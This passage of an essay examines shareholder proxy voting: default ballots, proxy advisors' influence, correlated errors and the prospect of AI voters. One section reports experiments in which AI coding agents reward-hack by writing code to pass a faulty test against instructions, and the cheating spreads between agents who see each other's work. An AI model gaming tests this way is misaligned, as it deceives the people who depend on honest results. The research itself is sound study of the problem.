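But the increases are modest. ISS opposed management on at least one item at 40% of meetings, and Glass Lewis did so at 45%. Funds vote by hand on 36% of ballots overall, so the estimates imply a rate of about 32% when neither advisor objects and 41% when both do. Even when both object, roughly six ballots in ten are cast without anyone at the fund submitting them. Funds can still have good control if the policy behind those ballots is good, but their attention doesn't shift much when the advisors object.

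The 36% probably also overstates how many separate judgments funds make. Large fund families usually have a central team that votes for most of their funds, and Hu and colleagues find that funds in these families that lack custom policies tend to vote on the same day and in the same direction. One analyst's decision can therefore appear as dozens of hand-submitted ballots. An employee can also submit a ballot by hand without reading it, and the measure still counts that as attention. Someone who studies a ballot for an hour, agrees with the default and lets the platform send it is counted as inattentive.

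The effect of custom policies is also hard to isolate. Institutions that care about voting are more likely both to buy one and to look at contested ballots, so the policy may not be what directs their attention. Comparing funds within the same family removes some of this problem. In that comparison, funds with custom policies were 14 percentage points *less* likely to vote by hand, although only a few families have both types of fund. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what a customising fund would have done without its policy. They also couldn't see the policies themselves, so they couldn't assess how good the rules were.

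Funds that use ready-made policies get little of the benefit. They hold about twice as many companies as other funds, and they rarely vote by hand on more than 5 to 7% of ballots, even at contested meetings. The model predicts this low rate of hand voting, since an owner who places little value on voting will use the policy to save time and won't spend that time on other ballots. These funds' auto-submitted ballots match the benchmark only about half the time, so a study based on match rates would class them among the most independent voters. Such a fund has made a real choice, for example to put workers' interests first by taking the Taft-Hartley policy, but it is in a poor position to notice if the policy starts to produce votes it would reject. Fund investors who pick from a menu of policies are probably in the same position.

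Very few funds in the sample had a ready-made policy, so such funds account for little of the overall pattern. The fifth of funds that receive only benchmark recommendations are a larger concern, because the records don't show whether each fund read the benchmark policy and agreed with it or never read it.

### A standing instruction and an unused override

In one enforcement case, the SEC (2022) charged Toews Corporation, an investment manager, over votes it cast between January 2017 and January 2022 for the funds it managed. Toews had told its voting service to support every management proposal and oppose every shareholder proposal. The service did so for more than 200 meetings, and nobody at Toews reviewed the materials for any of them. Toews had kept the right to instruct the service differently but never used it, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2022). Toews accepted a censure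 and a $150,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented in a statement reprinted by the Securities Industry Commentator, a legal news page. They pointed out that the order contained no finding that clients would have been better off with different votes or that Toews had a conflict of interest. A client and a manager can agree on a standing instruction if studying each ballot would cost more than it brings in. The commissioners also worried about small firms such as Toews, which had 17 employees in investment roles and about $1.25 billion under management.

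The cost argument is weaker for Toews than it sounds. At ten items per meeting and $20 of research per item, as in the earlier example of a fund's ballot, studying every item at 200 meetings would have cost about $40,000 over five years. That is $8,000 a year, or 64 cents per $100,000 of client money. The dissenters have a stronger point about a firm of the same size that held 500 companies, which would pay about $100,000 a year.

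Toews could have had real control without studying everything. The SEC's 2019 guidance, which the Manhattan Institute summarises, suggests that managers check a sample of pre-filled votes before the platform casts them, look harder at contested matters and review their voting policy at least once a year. Checking one meeting in ten would have cost Toews about $800 a year on the same assumptions, and it could have kept its rule while knowing what votes the rule produced. The SEC in effect penalised Toews for not checking, rather than for choosing a bad rule, and the case does not establish whether checking would have changed any votes.

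Managers may leave the override unused because of the effort involved. In the January 2026 speech on proxy voting, Brian Daly, the SEC division head, said that managers can override an advisor's default, but "we all know how much effort it takes" to override a default in any setting. On a voting platform, that effort goes into finding out which of several thousand defaults should be overridden, since entering the change takes seconds.

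Daly also asked whether clients should worry when a manager's votes on non-routine matters almost always match an advisor's standard policy. Comparing only these votes is a much better test than an overall match rate. On the 40 items where the advisor opposed management, the benchmark fund would match the advisor every time and the reading fund never would. But a high match rate on those items could not show whether the manager had thought about the advisor's policy before adopting it.

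### How often people catch errors in AI advice

Voting records also can't show how many of the defaults that funds left alone were mistakes, because most ballot items have no agreed right answer. In experiments on AI advice, researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can measure how often people accept them. Some of these experiments directly support Daly's remark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI-generated. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output automation bias.

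The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest to proxy voting, because it compares standing rules with case-by-case approval. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second had an AI model review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

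The group with standing rules did worst. Its 35 members faced 245 overreaching actions in total, and 148 went ahead, so they blocked about 40%. The differences Yan reports imply that people who had to approve each action blocked about 60%, and the AI reviewer about 54%.

Participants' approvals were more to blame than their rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them during the day, and they approved most of what they should have stopped. Of the 148 actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval and 15 ran automatically. Some participants may have been happy with an action they hadn't requested, and no one's real money or email was at risk. But the result suggests that asking for a human decision doesn't ensure much protection. It is also weak evidence against custom voting policies, which mostly settle the vote in advance, something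 Yan's participants seldom did.

A long run of approvals is weak evidence that a person trusts the system or has checked it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit an AI agent, makes this point, noting that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work. Funds that never override a default may have similar reasons.

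People also do badly on items where the AI has low confidence, the ones that most need human judgment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such items, 76 of which the model had got wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate when the model was right but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy when it was wrong. On these items, people who saw the model's output adopted wrong answers more often than not. The same imbalance did not appear when people worked on parts of the problem without seeing the model's answer. For contested votes, a fund could similarly have its analyst decide before seeing the pre-filled ballot.

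Expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice, but how much depends on the task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and US Army cadets at West Point did so in 3.9%. An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found far larger effects among 27 radiologists. They read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. The system was simulated and made more errors than a hospital would probably tolerate, so the drop may be a different size in practice.

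A reviewer's confidence doesn't help much if the checks are poor. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because their generic checks could not have revealed them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a medical education review, reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify, and that explanations of its reasoning don't reliably help. A fund manager who has four days to check an advisor's 40-page report before the vote is submitted automatically faces much the same problem.

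Good evidence also points the other way. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it, and three that tested experts on realistic work found much weaker effects. The survey suggests that much of the bias in such experiments comes from giving people no reason to check.

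A careful design can also make human review better than it was before AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examines debt cases that a court decides without hearing from the defendant, usually because the defendant has not responded. Staff at the Los Angeles court had about four minutes per case to check about 55 pages of documents against more than a dozen legal requirements. An audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct. Although people made every decision, the court's control over these judgments was partly nominal.

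The researchers then gave law students an AI assistant that recommended a finding on each requirement and linked it to the relevant passage in the file. Among 66 students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without. On requirements that took a lot of searching, errors fell by up to 62%. Worledge and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to the citations, which let users check the evidence without trusting the machine's reasoning. The students had more time than court staff, so a court that used the assistant to cut those four minutes to two might not see the same improvement.

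### Does the voting pattern carry over?

The experimental findings apply in part to fund managers. In the experiments, people check more when checking is easy and they have a reason to do it, and fund managers look at ballots more often when the stakes are higher or the outcome is disputed. The survey's contrast between experts and online workers also applies to funds. A manager who holds 5% of a company and faces a close merger vote is like the expert doing real work. A manager who holds 0.1% and is voting on a routine item may know just as much about companies, but with 10 cents of fees at stake, has about as little reason to check as an online worker paid by the task.

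In the experiments, people who reviewed a wrong default didn't always correct it. Suppose 100 pre-filled votes are wrong by the fund's own standards, all at meetings where both advisors oppose management. On the rough estimate above, someone submits 41 of those ballots by hand. If that person catches 60% of the errors, as Yan's case-by-case group did, the fund corrects about 25 votes and casts about 75 wrong ones. At 40%, it corrects about 16. Nobody has measured the catch rate for proxy votes, so these figures are only an illustration, but they suggest that most of the uncorrected errors would be among the 59 ballots submitted automatically.

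Experiments in which people have to approve each recommendation may therefore understate the problem with auto-submission, where the vote goes ahead if nobody acts. The study of West Point cadets, for example, measured only how often people followed wrong advice, not how often they failed to act because the system gave them no reason to. A fund with several thousand pre-filled votes is more likely to make the second mistake.

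The way funds decide which votes to examine is the part of the voting pattern least likely to carry over to AI. When a vote is contested, an advisor or an activist investor has usually said publicly that management is wrong, and companies often argue back. Funds can then focus their limited attention on the small number of ballots in dispute. An owner who receives recommendations from a single AI system, about decisions that nobody outside the company can see, would get no such warning.

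## Correlated votes and shared errors

If most investors took their answers from one source, a mistake in that source would affect many votes at once, and with fewer public disputes, investors would be less likely to notice it.

### Why voters agree

Two voters are correlated if knowing how one voted helps predict how the other did. On the usual scale, a correlation of 0 means that one vote doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that the two always match. The correlation between the voters' errors matters most for the quality of a decision, because two good voters will usually agree just by being right.

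Suppose two funds vote against the same director. They may both have noticed that the director missed half the board's meetings, or they may want the same things, as two union pension funds often would. They may also have followed the same advisor, or one may have copied the other. Funds that share facts or preferences have each still made a judgment, so their agreement carries some weight. If both followed one advisor, or one copied the other, the company counts one judgment twice.

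Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, similarly sort the reasons why votes match advice, and add a case that is harder to classify, in which an investor chooses an advisor because it already agrees with the advisor's policy. Such an investor has judged the policy but not the director. If the advisor misreads a director's attendance record, the investor votes wrongly along with the advisor's other clients, however carefully it chose the advisor.

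### An example with 101 shareholders

Suppose a company has 101 shareholders with equal stakes, who all vote on a proposal that is equally likely to raise or lower the company's value. The majority wins. Shareholders who study the proposal vote the right way 60% of the time. An advisor is right 70% of the time, and its followers vote as it recommends without studying the proposal themselves. The followers share the advisor's mistakes, but all other mistakes are independent.

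If all 101 study the proposal, the majority is right about 98% of the time, because on average 61 of them vote the right way and only 51 need to. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which shows that a large group can be very likely to reach the right decision by majority vote even if each member is only somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, provided that they err independently.

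Now let 20 of them follow the advisor. When the advisor is right, the majority is almost certain to be right too. When the advisor is wrong, all 51 right votes have to come from the other 81 shareholders, who produce 48.6 on average. They reach 51 about a third of the time, so the majority's overall chance of being right is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.33 ≈ 0.80

| Followers | Majority right when the advisor is right | Majority right when the advisor is wrong | Overall |
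|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 81% | 94% |
| 20 | almost 100% | about 33% | 80% |
| 40 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 70% |

Each follower is now right 70% of the time instead of 60%, but the group as a whole is right less often. With 40 followers, the other 61 shareholders almost never change the result, so the advisor in effect decides. With 20 followers, the advisor would have to be right about 97% of the time for the group to do as well as it would with no followers.

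With two followers, almost nothing changes. Matsusaka and Shu's figure of 2% for robo-voters implies roughly that situation, but it excludes partial followers, so the number of followers on any one item could be much higher.

The weakest assumption is that the diligent shareholders err independently. They all read the same proxy statement, and a misleading passage could fool many of them. A standard formula, which *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces to work by Boland and Ladha around 1990, converts N correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

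effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the average correlation between pairs of voters. If ρ is only 0.05, the 101 votes are worth about 17 independent ones, and a majority of 17 such voters is right about 80% of the time. A little shared error among careful shareholders would therefore do as much damage as 20 followers. The 98% is a best case, and measuring against it exaggerates what the followers cost.

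### How selling advice can crowd out research

The example fixes the number of followers, but in the model in *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019), shareholders choose whether to buy advice. A single advisor sets a fee for its recommendation. Before voting, each shareholder can buy the recommendation, pay for its own research, do both or do neither. Approving a good proposal adds 1 to the value of each share, approving a bad one subtracts 1, and rejecting a proposal changes nothing. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the expected value of voting per share is the probability that the majority is right minus one half. In the 101-shareholder example, that is 0.48 with no followers, 0.30 with 20 and 0.20 with 40.

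A shareholder who does research improves the decision for all the others at no charge. Buying a proxy adviser's recommendation helps the others less, because some of them already have it and, if it is wrong, everyone who follows it votes the wrong way. No shareholder has a reason to consider this difference when choosing between the two.

Malenko and Malenko (2016), an earlier draft of the same paper, explains the problem with a simple case. Research and advice cost the same, and all the other shareholders either follow the advisor or know nothing. The remaining shareholder's vote matters only if the others split evenly, and an even split doesn't indicate whether the advisor is right. So the shareholder picks whichever source is more accurate, even if the difference is tiny. If everyone in the example above reasoned this way, an advisor who was right 61% of the time would replace 101 researchers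 who were each right 60% of the time, and the majority would be right 61% of the time instead of 98%. Shareholders who knew that many of the others were doing research would have a reason not to follow the advisor, because an even split would then mean that most of the researchers had disagreed with the advisor.

In the full model, the advisor improves decisions only if its information is accurate enough, whatever fee it charges. The advisor also sets its fee in its own interest, which makes decisions worse. It charges little when its information is poor, which draws shareholders away from doing their own research, and charges more when its information is very good, so fewer of them buy it than would be best for the company. Malenko and Malenko conclude that weakening advisors' market power could make decisions worse, since cheaper advice of middling quality would displace more research.

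How far this applies to real shareholders depends on how much research they would do without an advisor, and managers of small stakes have little reason to do any. If all 101 shareholders would otherwise have guessed, an advisor who is right 70% of the time raises the majority's chance of being right from 50% to 70%. Malenko and Malenko accept that an advisor does no harm where nobody would have done any research, but they point out that the SEC's 2003 rule made it legally risky for an institution to make no effort.

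An advisor might even lead shareholders to do more research. *When Do Proxy Advisors Improve Corporate Decisions* (2026) assumes that the board knows at least as much about a proposal as any one shareholder. Without an advisor, shareholders would then rationally approve whatever the board proposes. An advisor who disagrees with the board gives some of them a reason to investigate. The small rise in hand-submitted ballots in the Glass Lewis records is consistent with this model, which requires only some shareholders to respond.

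### How many votes an advisor moves

An advisor's recommendations are closely correlated with voting results, but that could be because both respond to the same bad pay plan. Malenko and Shen (2018), in a letter to the SEC enclosing their 2016 article, describe a way to isolate the advisor's influence. In 2010 and 2011, ISS first screened companies by their one- and three-year shareholder returns. If both were below the industry median, ISS examined executive pay more closely. Companies just below this cut-off were much like those just above it, but they had a 25% chance of a negative recommendation on pay, compared with 10% for those just above.

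Support for the pay plans dropped at the same point. Malenko and Shen calculate that a negative recommendation reduced support by 25 percentage points. The drop disappeared in 2012, when ISS stopped using the rule, which is good evidence that the rule had caused it. The effect was larger at companies with many institutions that held small positions or traded often. Those investors have the least reason to do their own research, so the result also supports the view that owners delegate because forming their own judgment isn't worth the expense.

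Choi and colleagues estimated that ISS recommendations shift 6% to 10% of votes in uncontested director elections, much less than the 19% other researchers had found. The estimate fell once they accounted for facts that investors care about in their own right, such as poor attendance or a board that ignored a successful shareholder proposal.

These estimates give very different results in the 101-shareholder example. The majority is still right 94% to 97% of the time if 6 to 10 shareholders follow the advisor, but about 74% of the time if 25 do. Both estimates may be correct, because they concern different kinds of vote. Pay was a new and technical subject for most shareholders in 2010, while a director's attendance is easy to check. Malenko and Shen's method is better at isolating cause and effect, but its result applies strictly only to companies near the cut-off in those two years. They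 think the figure may hold more widely, because simpler estimates for other companies and later years were close to it.

Both figures include votes by investors who read the advisor's critical report, found it convincing and voted against the pay plan, so neither measures blind following alone. These investors used some judgment, although they would still repeat any factual mistake in the report. Choi and colleagues attribute much of ISS's influence to the information it supplies.

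### What custom policies change

In Malenko and Malenko's model, every buyer gets the same recommendation. In practice, most Glass Lewis clients have a custom policy, and Hu and colleagues report that custom recommendations differ from the benchmark on more than 20% of ballots. They argue that earlier research, including Malenko's own, probably overstated the importance of the shared recommendation. A change or misjudgment in the benchmark policy affects a client with a custom policy only where that policy follows the benchmark.

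Custom policies mainly remove the correlation that comes from adopting someone else's preferences, and do much less about the correlation that comes from relying on the same facts. Suppose an analyst at the advisor records a director's attendance as 70% when it was 90%. A union fund, a Catholic fund and an environmental fund may have very different policies, but if each opposes directors who attend less than 75% of meetings, all three will vote against this one, even though the software applied each policy correctly.

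If custom policies replace some of the funds' own research, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, shareholders as a group have fewer independent sources of information. Voting records would not reveal this loss, and votes could look more varied than before even though they were based on less knowledge.

### Shared algorithms and shared mistakes

Economists and computer scientists study the same problem as "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The familiar worry is a shock that the algorithm handles badly, like a blight in a field planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without a shock.

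In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next candidate on the ranking the first firm used, rather than getting an independent ranking from its own evaluator. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose whatever the other did, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

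*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) puts a limit on the damage. When each firm chooses the source that suits it best, the firms together still get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, however many firms and sources there are. The authors call this reassuring, though losing half would be a lot. The limit requires each source to be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Without that condition, there is no limit.

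Hiring differs from voting because firms compete for candidates, while all shareholders get the same result. But in both models, the group loses a second opinion even though each user becomes more accurate.

A second opinion from another company's language model may not be independent of the first. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that systems sharing components, such as training data or an underlying model, will tend to treat the same people in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested a version of this on more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models,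 even those from different companies with different designs.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions, a task closer to judging a director than a multiple-choice test is. They then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, so shared errors explain only part of the difference.

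Later studies convert such overlaps into effective votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72% of items, while Kohli calculated that equally good models with independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion. People's votes are not independent either, and a human comparison on Kohli's three datasets gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

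Better models still make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In a larger group that also included three Gemini models, two models from different companies shared about as many errors as two Gemini models did.

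A majority vote among models does not help much when the models make the same errors. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

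### Cheating that spreads between agents

All these studies tested models that worked separately. AI agents that can see each other's work may also copy it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how readily they do this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

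Agents of the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Labeling a cheat as failed gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw the rejected code still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and supplies a method that works, which would explain why a rejection only partly helps.

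Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. After a few rounds, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one. The cheating did not always last, and on a second problem all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

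Results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model on one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the percentages are a poor guide to other work. The experiments do show that a model can behave well when tested alone and badly in a group, with no change to the model or its instructions.

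AI voters have less to copy in a shareholder ballot, because American funds publish their votes after the meetings. An AI voter would normally see last year's votes rather than this week's, but it could still copy those. A system that looked up how large funds had voted on similar items, and treated unchallenged votes as acceptable, would be using a record much like the one in Vaid's experiments. If several funds ran agents on the same platform and the agents could read each other's notes, the setup would be even closer to those experiments.

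### Private AI voters compared with clients of two advisors

Some large investors, including JPMorgan, are now building their own systems. In *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?*, the lawyers Gonzalez-Sussman, Berenblat and Cohen expect this to fragment voting, because each investor will apply its own policy and any single "house view" will matter less. The measurements of shared errors give some reason to doubt this forecast for company boards.

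Suppose 100 investors with equal votes stop reading ballots, and half follow the ISS benchmark and half the Glass Lewis one. If the two advisors' mistakes are unrelated, the 100 votes are equivalent to two independent votes under the formula. If each investor instead used a private AI voter, the 100 votes would be equivalent to 2.5 independent votes at Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, or 1.8 at the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found for leading models. A hundred private systems could therefore provide about as much independent judgment as two proxy advisors, even if every investor bought a different product.

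This comparison understates the advisors' risk of shared error, since their mistakes are probably related, but it also overstates how uniformly their clients vote, since most don't follow a benchmark policy. Private AI voters would have their own instructions too. If one fund tells its system to oppose busy directors and another tells its system to ignore the matter, they will vote differently even if both use the same model. On questions of value, private AI voters could easily be as varied as clients with custom policies, and perhaps more varied, because writing instructions in plain English is cheaper than having an advisor turn them into code.

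Factual errors could do more harm with AI models than with proxy advisors. An advisor's mistake about attendance reaches only that advisor's clients, and the other advisor may get it right. If most leading models misread a confusing footnote in the same way, the error could affect nearly every fund that used one. Companies will also learn to write for these models. Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues already advise boards to draft their disclosures with AI models in mind. Clearer documents would help everyone, but a company that found wording that reliably swayed the common models could shift many votes at once without persuading anyone.

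Greater accuracy can offset the harm from correlated votes. In the example, twenty followers did no harm once their advisor was right 97% of the time. AI systems may well reach that level when reading a filing, but they may be much less accurate on a disputed merger, where the evidence is mixed and a second opinion is most useful.

None of these studies used shareholder ballots, so they don't show how often AI voters would make the same mistake on one. Researchers could test this directly by giving several systems the same past contested ballots, assigning each system a different voting policy, and planting a few errors in the filings. If the systems disagreed over policy but missed the same errors, private AI voting would have the same weakness as a shared advisor, and the weakness would be harder to see. It would also help to know which base models investors use, but they have little reason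 to publish this.

Even if the overlap turned out to be large, an individual owner would gain little by avoiding it. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, the group's effective votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The weaker models made different errors, but they were right only 66% of the time on their own. A fund that chose one of them for variety would cast worse votes itself, and most of the benefit would go to other shareholders.

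## The influence of whoever writes the default policy

Owners gain little by looking for a different voting policy, so many of them use the same one, and whoever wrote it gains influence over thousands of companies. That influence is the difference between how companies are run under the author's choices and how they would be run if the owners decided for themselves. The author decides the votes that nobody reviews and sets the options from which other people choose. Companies may also change what they do in advance to avoid unfavorable votes under the author's rules.

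Vote counts don't capture this last kind of influence. Suppose a board drops a feature of its pay plan that ISS dislikes. ISS then supports the plan, more than 90% of shareholders approve it, and the vote looks routine. Matsusaka and Shu's earlier count, in which robo-voters could have decided fewer than 2% of elections, would include this among the elections where the advisor made no difference.

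### Votes that follow the platform

The policy writer's influence is easiest to measure in votes. In *The proxy advisory industry*, Shu compares each proxy advisor's clients with other investors voting on the same item, so the quality of the director or proposal can't explain the difference. When ISS opposes a director, its clients are 20 percentage points more likely to vote against that director than investors who don't subscribe. For Glass Lewis, the gap is 13 points.

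Some clients may have picked an advisor because they already shared its views, so funds that buy advice from both firms provide a better test. Those that vote on ISS's platform agree with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those that vote on Glass Lewis's platform agree with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. These gaps may come largely from which recommendation the platform has already filled in, although a fund may also choose the platform of the advisor it trusts more.

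Clients with custom policies depend less on the benchmark, but they still rely on the advisor's analysts for the facts.

### Companies that comply in advance

*Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, 2015) is the best-known study of how companies anticipate proxy advisors' policies. It covers 2011, when most American companies first had to hold a say-on-pay vote. The advisors had already published their policies, so a board could estimate how its pay plan would fare and change it before the vote.

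Boards had good reason to do so. According to the May 2013 draft of the paper, which covers 2,008 companies, ISS opposed 13% of the pay plans. Those plans averaged 69% support, compared with 93% for the others, and no plan that ISS supported failed.

Companies have to announce major changes to executive pay in a Form 8-K filing. Larcker and colleagues read 733 of these filings from the eight months before the companies' proxy statements, leaving out any that also contained other important news. They classed a change as aligned if it clearly fitted the advisors' published policies. Common examples were share awards that depend on meeting performance targets and amendments to the payouts executives receive after a takeover. About 14% of the companies (275) made at least one aligned change.

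Several facts suggest that the advisors' policies prompted many of these changes. About 41% of the filings contained an aligned change, compared with 27% of a random sample of earlier filings from 2006 to 2010. Companies that made aligned changes were more likely to fail a simplified version of ISS's test of pay against performance, and more of their shares belonged to funds that tended to side with ISS. Neither pattern appeared in the earlier filings. In a separate survey of directors and executives, over 70% said the advisors' policies or guidance had influenced their pay programmes.

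Disney's board acted late enough for outsiders to see the process. It first argued that shareholders should ignore ISS's negative recommendation, then removed the feature ISS had objected to, and ISS changed its recommendation the same day. Other companies avoided the vote by meeting before the requirement took effect. In the final four days before it did, 37 companies held their annual meetings, up from seven in the same days a year earlier.

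Larcker and colleagues also argue that compliance cost shareholders money. After adjustment for the wider market, a company's shares did 0.44 percentage points worse on the day of the filing for each aligned change. For the median company in the sample, worth about $1.2 billion, that is a loss of roughly $5 million. They attribute this to institutions buying advice mainly to satisfy the law, and so paying too little for advisors to study what suits each company.

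The evidence that companies changed their pay plans to suit the advisors is much stronger than the evidence that shareholders lost by it. Share prices may have fallen because investors took a new pay plan as a sign of trouble ahead. Larcker and colleagues reply that earnings over the following year were no worse, and that the price falls were concentrated in filings made after the end of the financial year, when investors already knew how the shares had done. But the average fall was similar for filings made after the year-end (0.35%) and before it (0.27%), and the figure for the earlier filings is based on only 46 of them.

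Investors may also have hoped for bigger reforms. Or overpaid managers may have made a small concession to escape a hostile vote, and the shares may have fallen because this worked. In that case, the advisors' rules still failed shareholders, but because they were too easy to satisfy.

The types of change raise a further doubt. Amendments to takeover payouts increased most in 2011, from 23 in the earlier sample to 117, so they are the most likely to have been a response to the advisors. Yet shares in the companies that made them fell by only about 0.1%. Shares fell more, by 0.55%, at companies that added performance-based share awards, but these awards were already common before 2011.

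Dey, Starkweather and White (2024), in *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement*, use a cleaner design and reach a more favourable result. When a company's pay plan gets weak support, ISS reviews how the board deals with shareholders. Dey and colleagues compared companies just above and below the threshold for this review, which are probably similar in other ways. Those that came under review quickly began to engage more with their shareholders, the increase lasted, and shareholders seem to have valued it. ISS changed how these companies behaved, probably for the better, without having to win a vote.

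### Whom the author serves

An advisor can have a reason to slant its recommendations even without a conflict of interest. Ma and Xiong (2021), in *Information Bias in the Proxy Advisory Market*, model a single advisor whose clients all want the same thing. If the clients hold a mistaken belief, or care about something besides the company's value, they will pay more for recommendations that suit them, so the advisor supplies those. Slanted advice doesn't always harm the company. Rajan (2020) explains in *Paper Spotlight* that its higher price sometimes leads more shareholders to do their own research.

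Real clients often disagree with each other. Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice*, work out what a profit-maximising advisor does when some clients care more than others about social goals. In their model, a proposal is worth

θs + (1 − θ)r

to a fund, where r is its financial return, s is its social return, such as lower emissions, and θ is the weight the fund gives to the social return. Each fund also has a λ, which measures how much it cares about casting a vote that expresses its views. A fund that advertises its voting record has a high λ, while a small index fund may have a very low one. The advisor chooses a single weight, α, and recommends voting for a proposal whenever αs + (1 − α)r is above zero. It earns the most by setting α at the average of its clients' θ, counting each client in proportion to its λ.

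Suppose an advisor has 90 index funds with a θ of 0.1 and a λ of 1, and ten socially responsible funds with a θ of 0.8 and a λ of 9. Then

α = (90 × 1 × 0.1 + 10 × 9 × 0.8) / (90 × 1 + 10 × 9) = 81 / 180 = 0.45

A proposal with a social return of 2 and a financial return of −1 is worth 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 to an index fund, so 90 of the 100 clients would oppose it if they knew the facts. Under the advisor's weight, it is worth 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35, so the advisor recommends that all 100 clients vote for it. If the advisor had counted every client equally, α would have been 0.17 and the advisor would have recommended voting against the proposal.

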